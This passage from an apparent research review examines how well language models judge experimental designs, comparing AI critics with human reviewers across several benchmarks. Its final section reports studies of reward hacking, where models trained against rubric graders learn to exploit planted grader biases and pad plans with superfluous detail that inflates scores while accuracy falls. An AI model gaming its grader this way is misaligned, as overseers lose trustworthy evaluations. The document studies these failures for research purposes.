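The researchers then tried a strict prompt, which told models to choose "low" unless the evidence of rigour was clear and compelling. Average approval fell to 19.9% for weak proposals, but also to 36.2% for sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099 proposals. This may be partly because the prompt also told models to prefer "low" when information was incomplete, and GPT-5.4 took this literally, though a short extract always leaves something out. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, rejecting 72.2% of weak proposals and approving 66.4% of sound ones.

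With the strict prompt, the models rejected 63.8% of the sound proposals. To check whether the models had caught flaws that peer reviewers missed, the researchers looked only at the sound proposals whose papers the conference had singled out for special presentation after additional scrutiny. The models still rejected 61.3% of these, so most of the rejections were probably mistakes.

Classifying proposals by length alone was about as accurate as the average model. Ho and colleagues set a cut-off halfway between the average lengths of the sound and weak proposals. This rule approved 63.3% of the sound proposals and 41.5% of the weak ones. If the two groups were equally common, it would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 59% for the average model under the ordinary prompt. The rule had an advantage, however, because its cut-off was calculated using the correct classifications.

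The models' verdicts did nevertheless depend on the content. In another test, the researchers replaced the datasets and measures in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, leaving the hypotheses unchanged. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. So it can detect when an experiment is obviously unrelated to its hypothesis, but it often approves proposals with the less obvious flaws that occur in real submissions.

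### Why the models were lenient

Several simple explanations for the models' leniency do not fit the results. A version of the Qwen model that had not been trained to be helpful approved weak proposals at almost the same rate as the finished version, so that training does not seem to explain it. Larger Qwen models were mostly more lenient than small ones. Hiding the names of methods changed the results by about one percentage point, so the models were probably not just recognising famous papers. *ScholarEval*, the tool that compares plans with published research, still approved about two thirds of weak proposals at the strictest cut-off tested.

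Individual responses suggest that models sometimes notice a problem but give it too little weight. One weak proposal described a speech-processing system that would learn from both sound and video but need only one of them in use. Part of the hypothesis was that this would save computing power, but none of the listed metrics measured it. GPT-5.4 pointed out the omission but still approved the proposal, while Opus 4.6 suggested that the experiments might cover computing power implicitly. Ho and colleagues think that familiar datasets, baselines and other standard components may outweigh an unanswered question about the central claim in the models' assessments.

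The wording of the ordinary prompt may also have contributed. Before mentioning controls or measures, it described a "low" proposal as a weak scientific contribution and a "high" one as a strong contribution, so a model could have approved an unsound experiment because the idea seemed valuable.

Language models can be stricter than human reviewers, as they were in *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*. The models often compared real studies with an ideal but impractical design, and they missed context that specialists take for granted.

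A current model would probably approve fewer weak proposals than the 74.0% average in Ho and colleagues' tests, which included models that were already old, such as GPT-4o. Newer models have appeared since then, and on *Tampered ML*, Opus 4.6 scored about 43% and Opus 5 scored 77.9%. That benchmark is too different from Ho and colleagues' to show how many fewer weak proposals a current model would approve.

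### What an approval is worth

Suppose that half of the manager's proposals are sound. If a model approves a share *s* of the sound proposals and a share *w* of the weak ones, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an approved proposal is sound as

*s* / (*s* + *w*).

With the average rates under the ordinary prompt, this is 91.8 / (91.8 + 74.0), or about 55%, compared with the 50% chance the manager would have had without any review. Under the strict prompt it is 36.2 / (36.2 + 19.9), or about 65%.

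| Model and prompt | Approved, out of 100 | Chance that an approved proposal is sound | Chance that a rejected proposal is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model, ordinary prompt | 83 | 55% | 24% |
| Average model, strict prompt | 28 | 65% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 55 | 68% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 47 | 70% | 32% |

Under the ordinary prompt, the models approve almost everything, so a rejection is much more informative than an approval. The strict prompt makes approvals more informative, but a rejection is then very weak evidence of a flaw, and the manager would lose 32 of the 50 sound proposals.

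The manager could use both prompts, discarding the proposals that the ordinary prompt rejects and running those that the strict prompt approves. If the strict prompt never approved a proposal that the ordinary one rejected, about 55 of every 100 proposals would remain undecided. About a quarter of the discarded proposals would be sound, and about a third of the proposals the manager ran would be weak.

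The last two rows show that the choice of model and prompt matters a lot. But these combinations were the best of 24 on this benchmark, so they would probably do somewhat worse on new proposals. Even 70% is far below the 90% that a funder might want before approving a large trial of a risky drug.

### What the labels can show

These calculations treat the reviewers' ratings as correct. Several reviewers agreed on the ratings, and there are enough ratings to compare models reliably. But the reviewers had also seen the results, so they may have marked down a good plan because the researchers carried it out badly or overstated their conclusions. A model that approved such a plan would be right, but the calculations would count it as wrong.

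The experts who rated 327 proposals from the plan alone had the same information as the models, so their labels fit the task better than the reviewers' labels. The percentages that Ho and colleagues report imply that the two sets of labels agree on 260 of these proposals, or 80%. When they disagreed, the experts were usually stricter. They judged 50 of the 119 proposals that reviewers had rated sound to be unsound, and accepted only 17 of the 208 rated weak. This may be because the extracts omitted details that the full papers supplied, or because good results made the reviewers less critical of the methods.

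The models look lenient by either standard. Judged by the experts' labels, they approved 64.8% of the weak proposals and 91.1% of the sound ones under the ordinary prompt. Using these labels instead of the other set would raise the estimated chance that an approved proposal is sound from 55% to 58% under the ordinary prompt, and from 65% to 68% under the strict one. Among the 260 proposals on which both labels agreed, the models still approved 63.3% of the weak ones.

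Only one expert rated each proposal, so we can't tell how often a second expert would have agreed with the labels. Other research suggests that two experts would often have disagreed. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored the quality of 50 machine-written proposals, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.56. The best three AI judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of the two experts' scores, below the 0.63 or so expected of a third expert like the other two. That expected figure is higher than 0.56 because an average is less noisy than one person's score.

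AI judges also differ from experts when choosing between proposals. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 14 models matched experts' preferences about overall quality 59.5% to 72.6% of the time, and agreed with them least about feasibility. Both studies measured more than soundness, so some of the disagreement may be about which ideas are interesting.

Neither kind of label in *SoundnessBench* comes from running the experiments. The benchmark also leaves out borderline proposals, which a manager would receive and which both models and experts would probably judge less reliably.

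### Finding errors in finished papers

Researchers have tested AI critics more often on finished papers. Most of these studies plant errors, as Schroter and colleagues did at the *BMJ*.

*Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* tested models on planted problems, including missing baselines and unsuitable datasets. The models were told which aspect of the paper to examine and could name up to three limitations. GPT-4o found 52% of the problems, compared with 86% for people. MARG, the team of agents mentioned earlier, found 78% when it could look up related papers. The models were from 2024, but the gain from looking up papers suggests that some of their misses came from a lack of knowledge about the field.

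Other early results were worse. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, altered papers so that their results, conclusions and findings were no longer consistent, for example by turning a correlation into a causal claim. The changes did not significantly affect the AI-written reviews. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a later test on 115 of these papers, in which the best system mentioned 27% of the errors. It had noted some of the others in its working log but left them out of the final review.

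Models find more errors when explicitly asked to look for them. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two open models on 145 planted errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when one added sentence told them to verify the paper. They were also lenient. Their average scores for groups of papers ranged from 7.0 to 8.1, while human averages for the same groups ranged from 3.4 to 6.8.

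In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Given a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 63.9% of the errors in the machine-learning papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.1%. A prompt of almost 1,000 lines that told the models what to check raised these figures to 81.1% and 51.1%. When the systems reviewed unaltered papers, under 10% of most systems' objections were clearly false, but objections to the mathematics were much less reliable.

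The errors behind these percentages were mostly inconsistent numbers, faulty equations, contradictions and misreported citations. A careful reader can find many of these from the text or by looking up a reference. Zubeldia and colleagues left out missing controls and inadequate experiments because these seldom have a clear right answer. An AI critic that does well on their test could still overlook the honesty team's missing neutral arm.

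Models can sometimes find serious design flaws in published work too. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) describes a published study of a system that recognises gestures for drone rescue operations. Several models, given only the published study, independently pointed out that its training and test data were not properly separated. A single case cannot show how often models find such flaws, or how often they would report the same flaw in a sound study.

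### Listing flaws instead of giving verdicts

An AI critic is more useful for listing possible flaws than for deciding whether to run an experiment. If a model identifies a problem but dismisses it, as GPT-5.4 did with the missing measure in the speech-processing proposal, its approval misleads the manager. If the manager instead asks for every possible flaw, the missing measure appears on the list and a person can decide how much it matters.

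In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted 713 errors in papers, each invalidating a central claim, and asked models to rank the passages most likely to contain a serious error. GPT-5 included the planted error among its top three passages 19.2% of the time and among its top ten 39.1% of the time. Someone who checked all ten passages would still miss the error in about three papers out of five, so finding nothing serious in them is no reason to certify a design.

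The manager can also ask about one kind of flaw at a time. Ebadian and colleagues found that naming the category helped models. Nobody knows in advance which flaw a real plan has, but there are few enough categories to ask about them all. This would probably produce more false alarms, because a model asked to find a confound in a sound design might well invent one. Their test didn't measure this, since one of the two designs always contained the named flaw.

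A specific objection is easier to check than an overall verdict. A score of 72 out of 100 doesn't identify a problem to investigate. But if a model objects that the honesty team uses the same classifier to choose the dialogues and grade the answers, anyone can confirm this by reading the plan. Deciding whether it could change the result takes more knowledge, but the team at least knows what to discuss.

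Someone still has to sort through the criticisms. In *UnexpectedParrots*, the researcher reads them beside the study plan and chooses which to act on before a model revises the plan. The researchers in its user study knew their subjects well, but a manager with several hundred proposals may not know the subject of each one.

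## Whether judging a design takes as much expertise as producing one

A manager with several hundred proposals can't be an expert in all of their subjects, so it matters whether judging a design takes less expertise than producing one. Judging does take less time. Two reviewers of a Registered Report might spend 12 hours on a plan that took six weeks to write. That doesn't show that judging takes less expertise, since a surgeon needs a surgeon's training even to give a second opinion in twenty minutes.

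### Why judging might take less expertise

A designer has to choose from many possible designs, while a reviewer has to assess only one. If each of the eight parts of the grower's plan has five reasonable options, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 possible designs. A reviewer can check the eight choices the grower made and the 28 pairs of choices that might clash, which is 36 checks.

This comparison exaggerates the reviewer's advantage, because designers rarely start from nothing. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had human experts design series of machine-learning experiments, then classified the submissions. About 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined several published components more or less unchanged, and 8% altered a component. A designer who adapts a published experiment considers far fewer than 390,625 options. The reviewer's 36 checks also depend on how well the reviewer knows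 what counts as a clash.

Reviewers can specialise in one kind of flaw, whereas a designer has to get everything right. A statistician who knows only about power can show that the honesty team's 20 prompts are too few, and can do the same for hundreds of other plans. Journals that add a statistical reviewer rely on this division of labour. But before approving a design, a funder needs every relevant specialist, so judging it may take no less expertise in total than producing it. Specialists can also miss flaws that require knowledge of two fields to spot. An expert on measurement could approve the honesty plan without knowing that fine-tuned models pick up the style of their training examples, and an expert on fine-tuning could approve it by assuming that the classifier is accurate.

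A third advantage is that a reviewer may have information that the author lacked. For example, a reviewer may have read that training on ordinary chat examples can make a model more truthful. They can then ask the honesty team about extra training, even if they could never have discovered the effect themselves. AI critics found more flaws when they could look up related papers or knew which category of flaw to look for. An expert still has to produce and select this information, but many reviewers can use one expert's notes. Some developers give an AI grader a list of requirements that the author of the plan can't see.

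### Why it might take the same expertise

Someone who can't cook can tell that a soup is too salty by tasting it, but a reviewer has to judge an experimental design from the plan alone, before there are any results.

To notice a missing control, a reviewer has to imagine the design with that control and see why its results would support a different conclusion, which is part of a designer's job. Refuting a design takes less of this work than certifying it, because the reviewer needs to imagine only one better version to refute it, but has to consider every version that might be better in a way that matters to certify it.

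The reviewer also has to know whether a proposed repair would work. Casademunt and colleagues found that the apparent benefit of ordinary training disappeared when a different model wrote the answers in the training examples. A reviewer who doesn't know about results like this can give the textbook advice to use "a neutral control", but can't tell whether the revised plan is any better.

Finally, a reviewer has to judge how serious each flaw is. To decide whether the extra training is a minor caveat or invalidates the honesty team's conclusion, the reviewer has to know how language models respond to training. The team needed the same knowledge to design the experiment well.

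### Experts and models choosing between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers will prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals of 200 to 250 words, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored them from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant the idea might have come from a typical language model, 3 from a junior research scholar, and 5 from an experienced full-time researcher. Only 20 of the 1,071 scores were 5s.

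Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers who were not in the same discussion. Before the discussions, they agreed 53% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time if the researcher being compared was strongly confident.

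Discussion alone did not produce this improvement, since agreement across all levels of confidence was 49% afterwards, slightly lower than before. Among strongly confident preferences it rose from 59% to 68%, but these were only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion, so chance may explain part of the rise. Researchers who had discussed a proposal seemed to know when their judgement was reliable, though it was unreliable most of the time.

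The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher scored the two at least two points apart and was strongly confident in that preference after discussion. The other researchers' scores agreed with the preference on an estimated 77% of pairs. This estimate is rough, partly because it often combines scores from two people who each rated only one of the proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement.

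The best of 19 language models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. A model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of such tests, so Fable 5 was barely better than chance. If all 19 models had guessed independently, there would be a nearly 40% chance that at least one scored above that range.

Fable 5 seems to have been doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. When two proposals answered the same question, models tended to choose the one that answered it more directly, although the instructions told them not to focus on this. Removing the question from the prompt improved their accuracy on these pairs by 17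 percentage points.

### Ten minutes per proposal

Neither the researchers nor the models spent long on each judgment. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal in total. That is enough time to read a 250-word proposal several times, but hardly enough to look up earlier work. The models wrote between a few hundred and several thousand tokens (word fragments) per comparison.

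The recorded discussions give some idea of what more time would achieve. A language model sorted the disagreements by cause:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
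| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

More time would probably reduce misreading, and a literature search would help with unfamiliar work. Neither would do much about the most common cause of disagreement, which was that both researchers understood the plan but had different expectations of how the system would behave. An outsider would have had even less basis for deciding who was right.

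The comparison between models and people is also uneven. The researchers whose scores produced the 77% estimate had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models had no such discussion. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences, so the benchmark partly measures how well a model predicts that person's taste.

A low score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a model can't judge soundness. The researchers' overall scores combined the importance of the question with the quality of the approach. They were also told not to penalise a poor choice of model or dataset, because the team could fix that later. A sound plan on an unimportant question could therefore score lower than a plan with a fixable flaw on an important one. Opus 5 scored near chance on this benchmark, but it was one of the best models at choosing the sounder design in each of Ebadian and colleagues' pairs.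 It seems to be much better at spotting flaws than at predicting what safety researchers value.

Similarly, in biology, Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 found the model highly capable of supporting literature reviews and computational analysis, but poorly calibrated about how novel an idea was and which technical details mattered most (quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

### Designing experiments with feedback

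Models do much better when they design experiments and see the results. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, models and human experts each worked on machine-learning problems with a clear numerical goal. One sample problem, not used in the study itself, was to choose the training text that would make a small language model best at predicting text in nine languages.

The designer described an experiment in words, and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran it on a single graphics processor. The designer then read the report, including a score on validation data, and planned the next experiment. This continued until the designer had used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours had passed. The final score came from separate test data that the designer never saw.

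Twenty-four experts attempted eight tasks, with at least two on each task. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before they started. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task was the standard for comparison.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured each model's compute multiplier, the ratio

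*m* = *C*ₑ / *C*ₘ,

where *C*ₑ is the processor time the expert needed to reach a certain score and *C*ₘ is the time the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. The score used for the comparison is the final score of whichever did worse.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, but excluding it for everyone hardly changed the result. The study set a high standard by comparing a typical run of the model with the best human attempt.

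An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, about 30 times as much. The experts earned $119 an hour, so if the coding agent and processor cost about the same in both cases, a human attempt took around 75 hours of paid work.

### Why the two results are compatible

The two tests in these studies differ in too many ways to show that designing experiments is now easier for models than judging them.

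| | Baig and colleagues | Jaffe and Sherburn |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose between two short proposals | Design one experiment after another |
| Feedback | None | A report and score after each experiment |
| Correct answer | The proposal that a researcher preferred | None; test data determine the score |
| What a good score shows | Agreement with experts about importance and soundness | Rapid progress towards a fixed goal |
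| Best model | 60%, against an estimated 77% for researchers | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert |

Designers get feedback that lets them recover from mistakes, but someone reviewing a plan before it is run does not. A designer who tries a bad idea loses a few hours of processor time, sees a poor score and tries something else.

Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and validation scores on four tasks to test how much feedback matters. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, either fall could be due to chance. The experts could see the scores, so the lower multipliers understate how the models would compare with people under the same conditions. Still, the models lost roughly half their efficiency, as one would expect if they relied heavily on feedback.

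In another part of the study, which was closer to advance review, models predicted an experiment's score from its description and the results of earlier experiments in the same series. Across 1,173 experiments, the best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of a crude guess (that the score would stay the same) and the highest that random variation would allow. A designer who can predict a result need not run the experiment, but a correct prediction doesn't show that the experiment would answer its question. In the fertiliser trial, for example, the soil could make the difference in yield very easy to predict.

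The tasks also largely avoided the honesty plan's worst problems. The study supplied the question and the measure, and the goal was a higher score, so the measure was unlikely to mismatch the goal. Confounds also mattered less, because a designer who changed the training text and the learning rate together and saw the score rise could keep both changes without knowing which one helped. A scientist who wanted to know whether the text made the difference would need another experiment. A model could therefore do very well on these tasks and still design a poor test of honesty training.

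### Two skills that can come apart

Both studies contain evidence that designing and judging are at least partly separate skills in language models. Opus 5 was about as efficient as the best experts on the four tasks just mentioned and chose well between Ebadian and colleagues' designs, but it did no better than chance at predicting safety researchers' preferences. The leading models' efficiency multiplier for designing experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but in August 2026 Fable 5 was still the only model that Baig and colleagues found to predict those preferences better than chance, and it did so only narrowly.

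A model can also choose good experiments while being a poor judge of their results. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much the score varied between runs of the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training), so it could mistake luck for progress. Its multiplier was still 1.68, but the margin of error was too wide to show that it had beaten the experts.

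Judging and producing designs may be more closely linked skills in people than in language models. Most researchers learn to review designs by designing experiments and seeing them fail, so someone who is good at one has usually practiced the other. A language model can learn from millions of published criticisms without ever running an experiment, or it can be trained heavily on tasks that have a score and very little on others.

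### A fair comparison

To find out whether judging a design takes less expertise than producing one, researchers would need the same people and models to do both on the same set of questions. They could choose, say, 40 questions in a field where later experiments have shown which flaws matter. Participants, ranging from newcomers to veterans, would each design experiments for 20 of the questions and judge other people's designs for the remaining 20, so that nobody judged a design with their own solution in mind.

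Participants would need to produce and judge designs under the same conditions. Either everyone would get feedback or nobody would, and the organisers would record how long each design and each verdict took. Half of the designs to be judged should be sound, because otherwise a participant could do well by rejecting everything. A panel that knew the later experiments would check the participants' own designs for the same flaws it expected them to find in other people's. The panel should judge only soundness, not importance.

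The most informative result would be how steeply performance on each task fell as experience decreased. If newcomers designed poor experiments but judged designs almost as well as veterans, judging would take less expertise than designing. If they did equally badly at both, reviewers would need as much expertise as designers, even if each review took only ten minutes. The organisers could run the same comparison on model versions of different ability, with the same limit on reasoning for both tasks.

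Such a test might well give different answers for different flaws, and it would help to report them separately.

### Which flaws are cheaper to judge

Judging a design takes much less expertise than producing one when the reviewer is looking for flaws that can be checked against a rule. Someone who has never run a trial can see that a plan doesn't mention random assignment or that it uses the same data for training and testing. Software can make some of these checks. A small sample is also easy to spot, but deciding whether the expected effect is realistic takes the same knowledge in reviewing a plan as in writing one.

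Only part of judging a design's controls takes less expertise than choosing them. A reviewer with general training in experiments can identify a missing control, but a specialist should decide whether the team has fixed the problem.

Recognizing a known confound in a design takes less expertise than discovering it. Once someone has published the effect of ordinary training on honesty, for example, a reviewer or an AI critic with access to the literature can raise it against every similar plan. But estimating whether the confound is large enough to matter in a new experiment takes knowledge of the system being studied, and nobody can look up a confound that the field has not yet noticed. The reviewer needs to know much less about the system when the team can assign the factor under test at random without changing anything else.

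Measure mismatches are the hardest flaws to judge with less expertise than the plan's writer needed, and judging one may even take more. The honesty team only had to know how to run a classifier, but its reviewer has to know how classifiers fail and how fine-tuning changes a model's style. This is a particular problem for the manager with several hundred machine-written proposals, because a language model can write a plausible plan with a bad measure in minutes. If the manager can get only one hour of a specialist's time for a plan, the specialist should probably spend most of it on what the experiment measures.

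## When proposals are optimised to satisfy their reviewers

The manager with several hundred machine-written proposals will probably run only those that score best. Some selection may also have happened before the proposals arrived. A language model can write a hundred versions of a plan, score them with an AI critic and submit the one that scores best. A developer can also train the model on the critic's scores, so that it writes high-scoring plans from the start. Researchers have mostly tested reviewers on designs that went through neither process, so reviewers may catch fewer flaws in plans that did than those tests suggest.

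### Choosing the best-scored plan

A reviewer's score is the plan's true quality plus the reviewer's error:

*S* = *Q* + *E*.

A plan can score well because it is good or because the reviewer overrates it, and the best-scored plan in a large pile usually benefits from both. Suppose that quality and error vary equally and independently, each following a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 values from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. The share of this that reflects quality is, on average,

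var(*Q*) / (var(*Q*) + var(*E*)) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2.

The winner's quality is therefore only about 1.8 above average, and the rest of its score is error.

| Plans to choose from | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Average quality of the best plan in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Choosing by score still beats choosing at random, which would give an average quality of 0. But a manager who takes the scores at face value will expect twice the improvement they actually get, and the shortfall grows with the number of plans. A less accurate reviewer can also produce a higher top score. If the reviewer's errors varied twice as much as quality, the best of 100 plans would score 5.6 instead of 3.5, but its quality would be only 1.1.

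Real errors may follow a less convenient pattern. Suppose 1 plan in 100 has a feature that makes the reviewer overrate it by an extra 6 points. A pile of 1,000 contains about ten of these, and the winner will almost always be one of them. The winner's quality will average 1.1 instead of 2.3, about what the manager would get by choosing from a pile of ten.

### Training for a high score

Training changes what a model writes, whereas selection only picks from what it already writes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If each round of training doubled the odds of the feature that appears in 1 plan in 100, the feature would appear in 56% of plans after seven rounds and 91% after ten. If it also made plans worse, their average quality could fall while their scores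 rose. This is over-optimisation, and it explains how training can do worse than picking the best of a hundred plans written by the untrained model.

Training amplifies a grader's errors only when they repeat. Chance overratings of individual plans tend to cancel out over many rounds, but a grader that overrates every plan with a certain feature will keep rewarding that feature. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore divide the error into systematic bias and random noise. Bias normally can't be observed directly, so they planted a known one in the grader. In six of eight set-ups, the model learned to exploit it after 68 to 478 training steps. In three of those six, which used medical questions, the models scored 36.1 to 44.4 on a medical test, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without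 the planted bias. The two remaining set-ups showed no exploitation, perhaps because the model rarely produced the overrated feature.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports experiments with mathematics problems in which training first amplified the grader errors that the model already triggered often, and did so only on hard problems. This suggests that a reviewer's bias matters more if the model already tends to trigger it.

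### A model trained to write research plans

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans in this way. Their training material came from published papers. From each paper, a language model extracted a research goal, a rubric of requirements for a good plan, and a summary of the paper's own solution. A second model selected the best example from each paper and cut its rubric from 15 items to 10. The machine-learning training set had 6,872 goals.

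One goal was to design an automatic system for improving the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some rubric items, such as full automation, repeated requirements from the goal. Others, such as a way to decide when to stop revising, came from the paper's solution.

The model in training, a version of Qwen with 30 billion parameters, saw only the goal. A frozen copy of the original model graded its plans with the help of the rubric and the solution summary. This gave the grader information that the plan's author lacked, which should make judging easier than producing. The grader also checked the part of the plan relevant to each item against seven general guidelines, including whether it was specific, overlooked any flaws or cost more than necessary. An item counted as satisfied only if the grader found no violation. The reward was

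number of satisfied items / number of items − penalty,

where the penalty was 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words or broke a formatting rule, and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfied all ten items in 751 words would therefore earn nothing.

Goel and colleagues added the word limit because plans had grown much longer in early experiments. A longer plan has more chances to satisfy each item, and language models acting as judges tend to give longer text higher scores. The limit applied only to the finished plan, so the model could still reason at length before writing it.

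Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 new goals. Three experts judged each pair, taking 45 minutes per judgement and 225 hours in total.

| What the experts compared | How often they preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meeting the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
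| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. This is good evidence that training on rubrics can improve plans, because the experts' scores played no part in the training, so the model could not have learned to exploit their particular errors. The soundness question covered whether a plan checked for confounders and competing hypotheses, which is close to what a design reviewer needs to know. But nobody ran the plans, and experts may give too much credit to designs that look specific, as AI critics do.

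The lower feasibility ratings probably reflect a weakness in the grader. Its guidelines included a check for unnecessary cost and effort, and it rated the plans as more efficient as training went on. But Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model that Goel and colleagues kept out of the training, rated them as less efficient. A manager who ran the trained model's plans might get better controls but also pay for unnecessary steps.

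The overall scores also diverged after about 120 steps, when the training grader's scores kept rising but Sonnet's no longer kept pace. Plans from later in training contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect inflated the smaller training grader's scores. They therefore used the version from step 100 as their main model. The experts' 70% preference applies to this version, which predates the divergence. The experts did not compare it with later versions, which they might have liked less.

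### Sample sizes worked backwards

People also adjust proposals to satisfy reviewers. Funders, ethics boards and journals often require a sample-size calculation. The "sample size samba" mentioned earlier, which the trial methodologists Kenneth Schulz and David Grimes described in 2005, is a way to meet this requirement with however many participants are available.

For a comparison of two averages, the smallest effect that *n* participants per group can detect with 80% power is about

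*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*),

where *d* is measured in standard deviations. A hospital that can recruit 50 patients per group gets *d* = 0.56. Its protocol can then state that the trial needs 50 patients per group to detect an effect of 0.56, and a reviewer who repeats the calculation will find it correct. If a realistic effect is 0.3, the trial has only 32% power and would need about 175 patients per group to reach 80%. The hospital has met the requirement for a calculation, but its trial is no more likely to detect the effect.

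Nobody knows how common this is, partly because the finished calculation looks the same whichever number the researchers chose first. Cook, Hislop and colleagues (2014), in *Use of methods for specifying the target difference in randomised controlled trial sample size calculations*, asked trialists about their most recent trial in a survey that 34 of 61 recipients answered. The trialists had usually planned to detect an effect that patients, doctors or another interested group would consider important. The effect was mostly also realistic, and sometimes it led to an achievable sample size. These reasons can overlap, so the survey doesn't show how often researchers started from the sample available to them. *Choosing the target difference ('effect size') for a randomised controlled trial*, a plan for developing guidance on the subject, notes that setting a sample size is more complex than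 trial reports suggest.

Researchers often publish trials without justifying the effect they assumed when calculating the sample size. *Definition, analysis, reporting, and interpretation of perioperative bleeding in randomized controlled trials* reviewed 115 studies, of which 90 reported a sample-size calculation based on their main outcome. Of those 90, 34 gave no justification for the assumed effect, and only ten based it on a clinically important difference. Without a justification, a reviewer can't tell whether the researchers chose the effect to support a sample size they had already decided on.

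Some researchers explain the compromise openly. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes a German experiment that needed people who knew how to assess a witness's credibility. The researchers assumed a medium-sized effect, partly because they expected a useful treatment to have an effect at least that large and partly because few suitable people were available. This gave a target of 206 participants, but soon after data collection began, they found they could not reach even that number. A reviewer who reads such an explanation can judge whether the smaller experiment is worth running. If reviewers automatically reject every plan that admits a practical limit, researchers have a reason not to mention it.

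### A stronger grader

A manager can find out how much of a winning score is error by asking a second reviewer to score the winner. In the example with 100 plans, a second reviewer whose errors were independent of the first reviewer's would give the winner about 1.8 on average, instead of 3.5. If the two reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second score would average about 2.7, and the drop would equal only half of the error.

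The same comparison can show a developer when to stop training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics with a cheap grader. Every 20 steps, they also scored its answers with a stronger grader that cost 20 times as much. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the cheaper grader's score kept rising, reaching 72%.

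Training against the stronger grader from the start helps but does not solve the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three leading models check whether a model deserved credit on the rubric items where it had just begun to earn it. On medical questions, the share of these items that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one.

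Even a grader that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, while less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. Rubrics for experimental designs could easily have the same imbalance, because writing "includes a control condition" is much easier than listing all the ways a control could fail.

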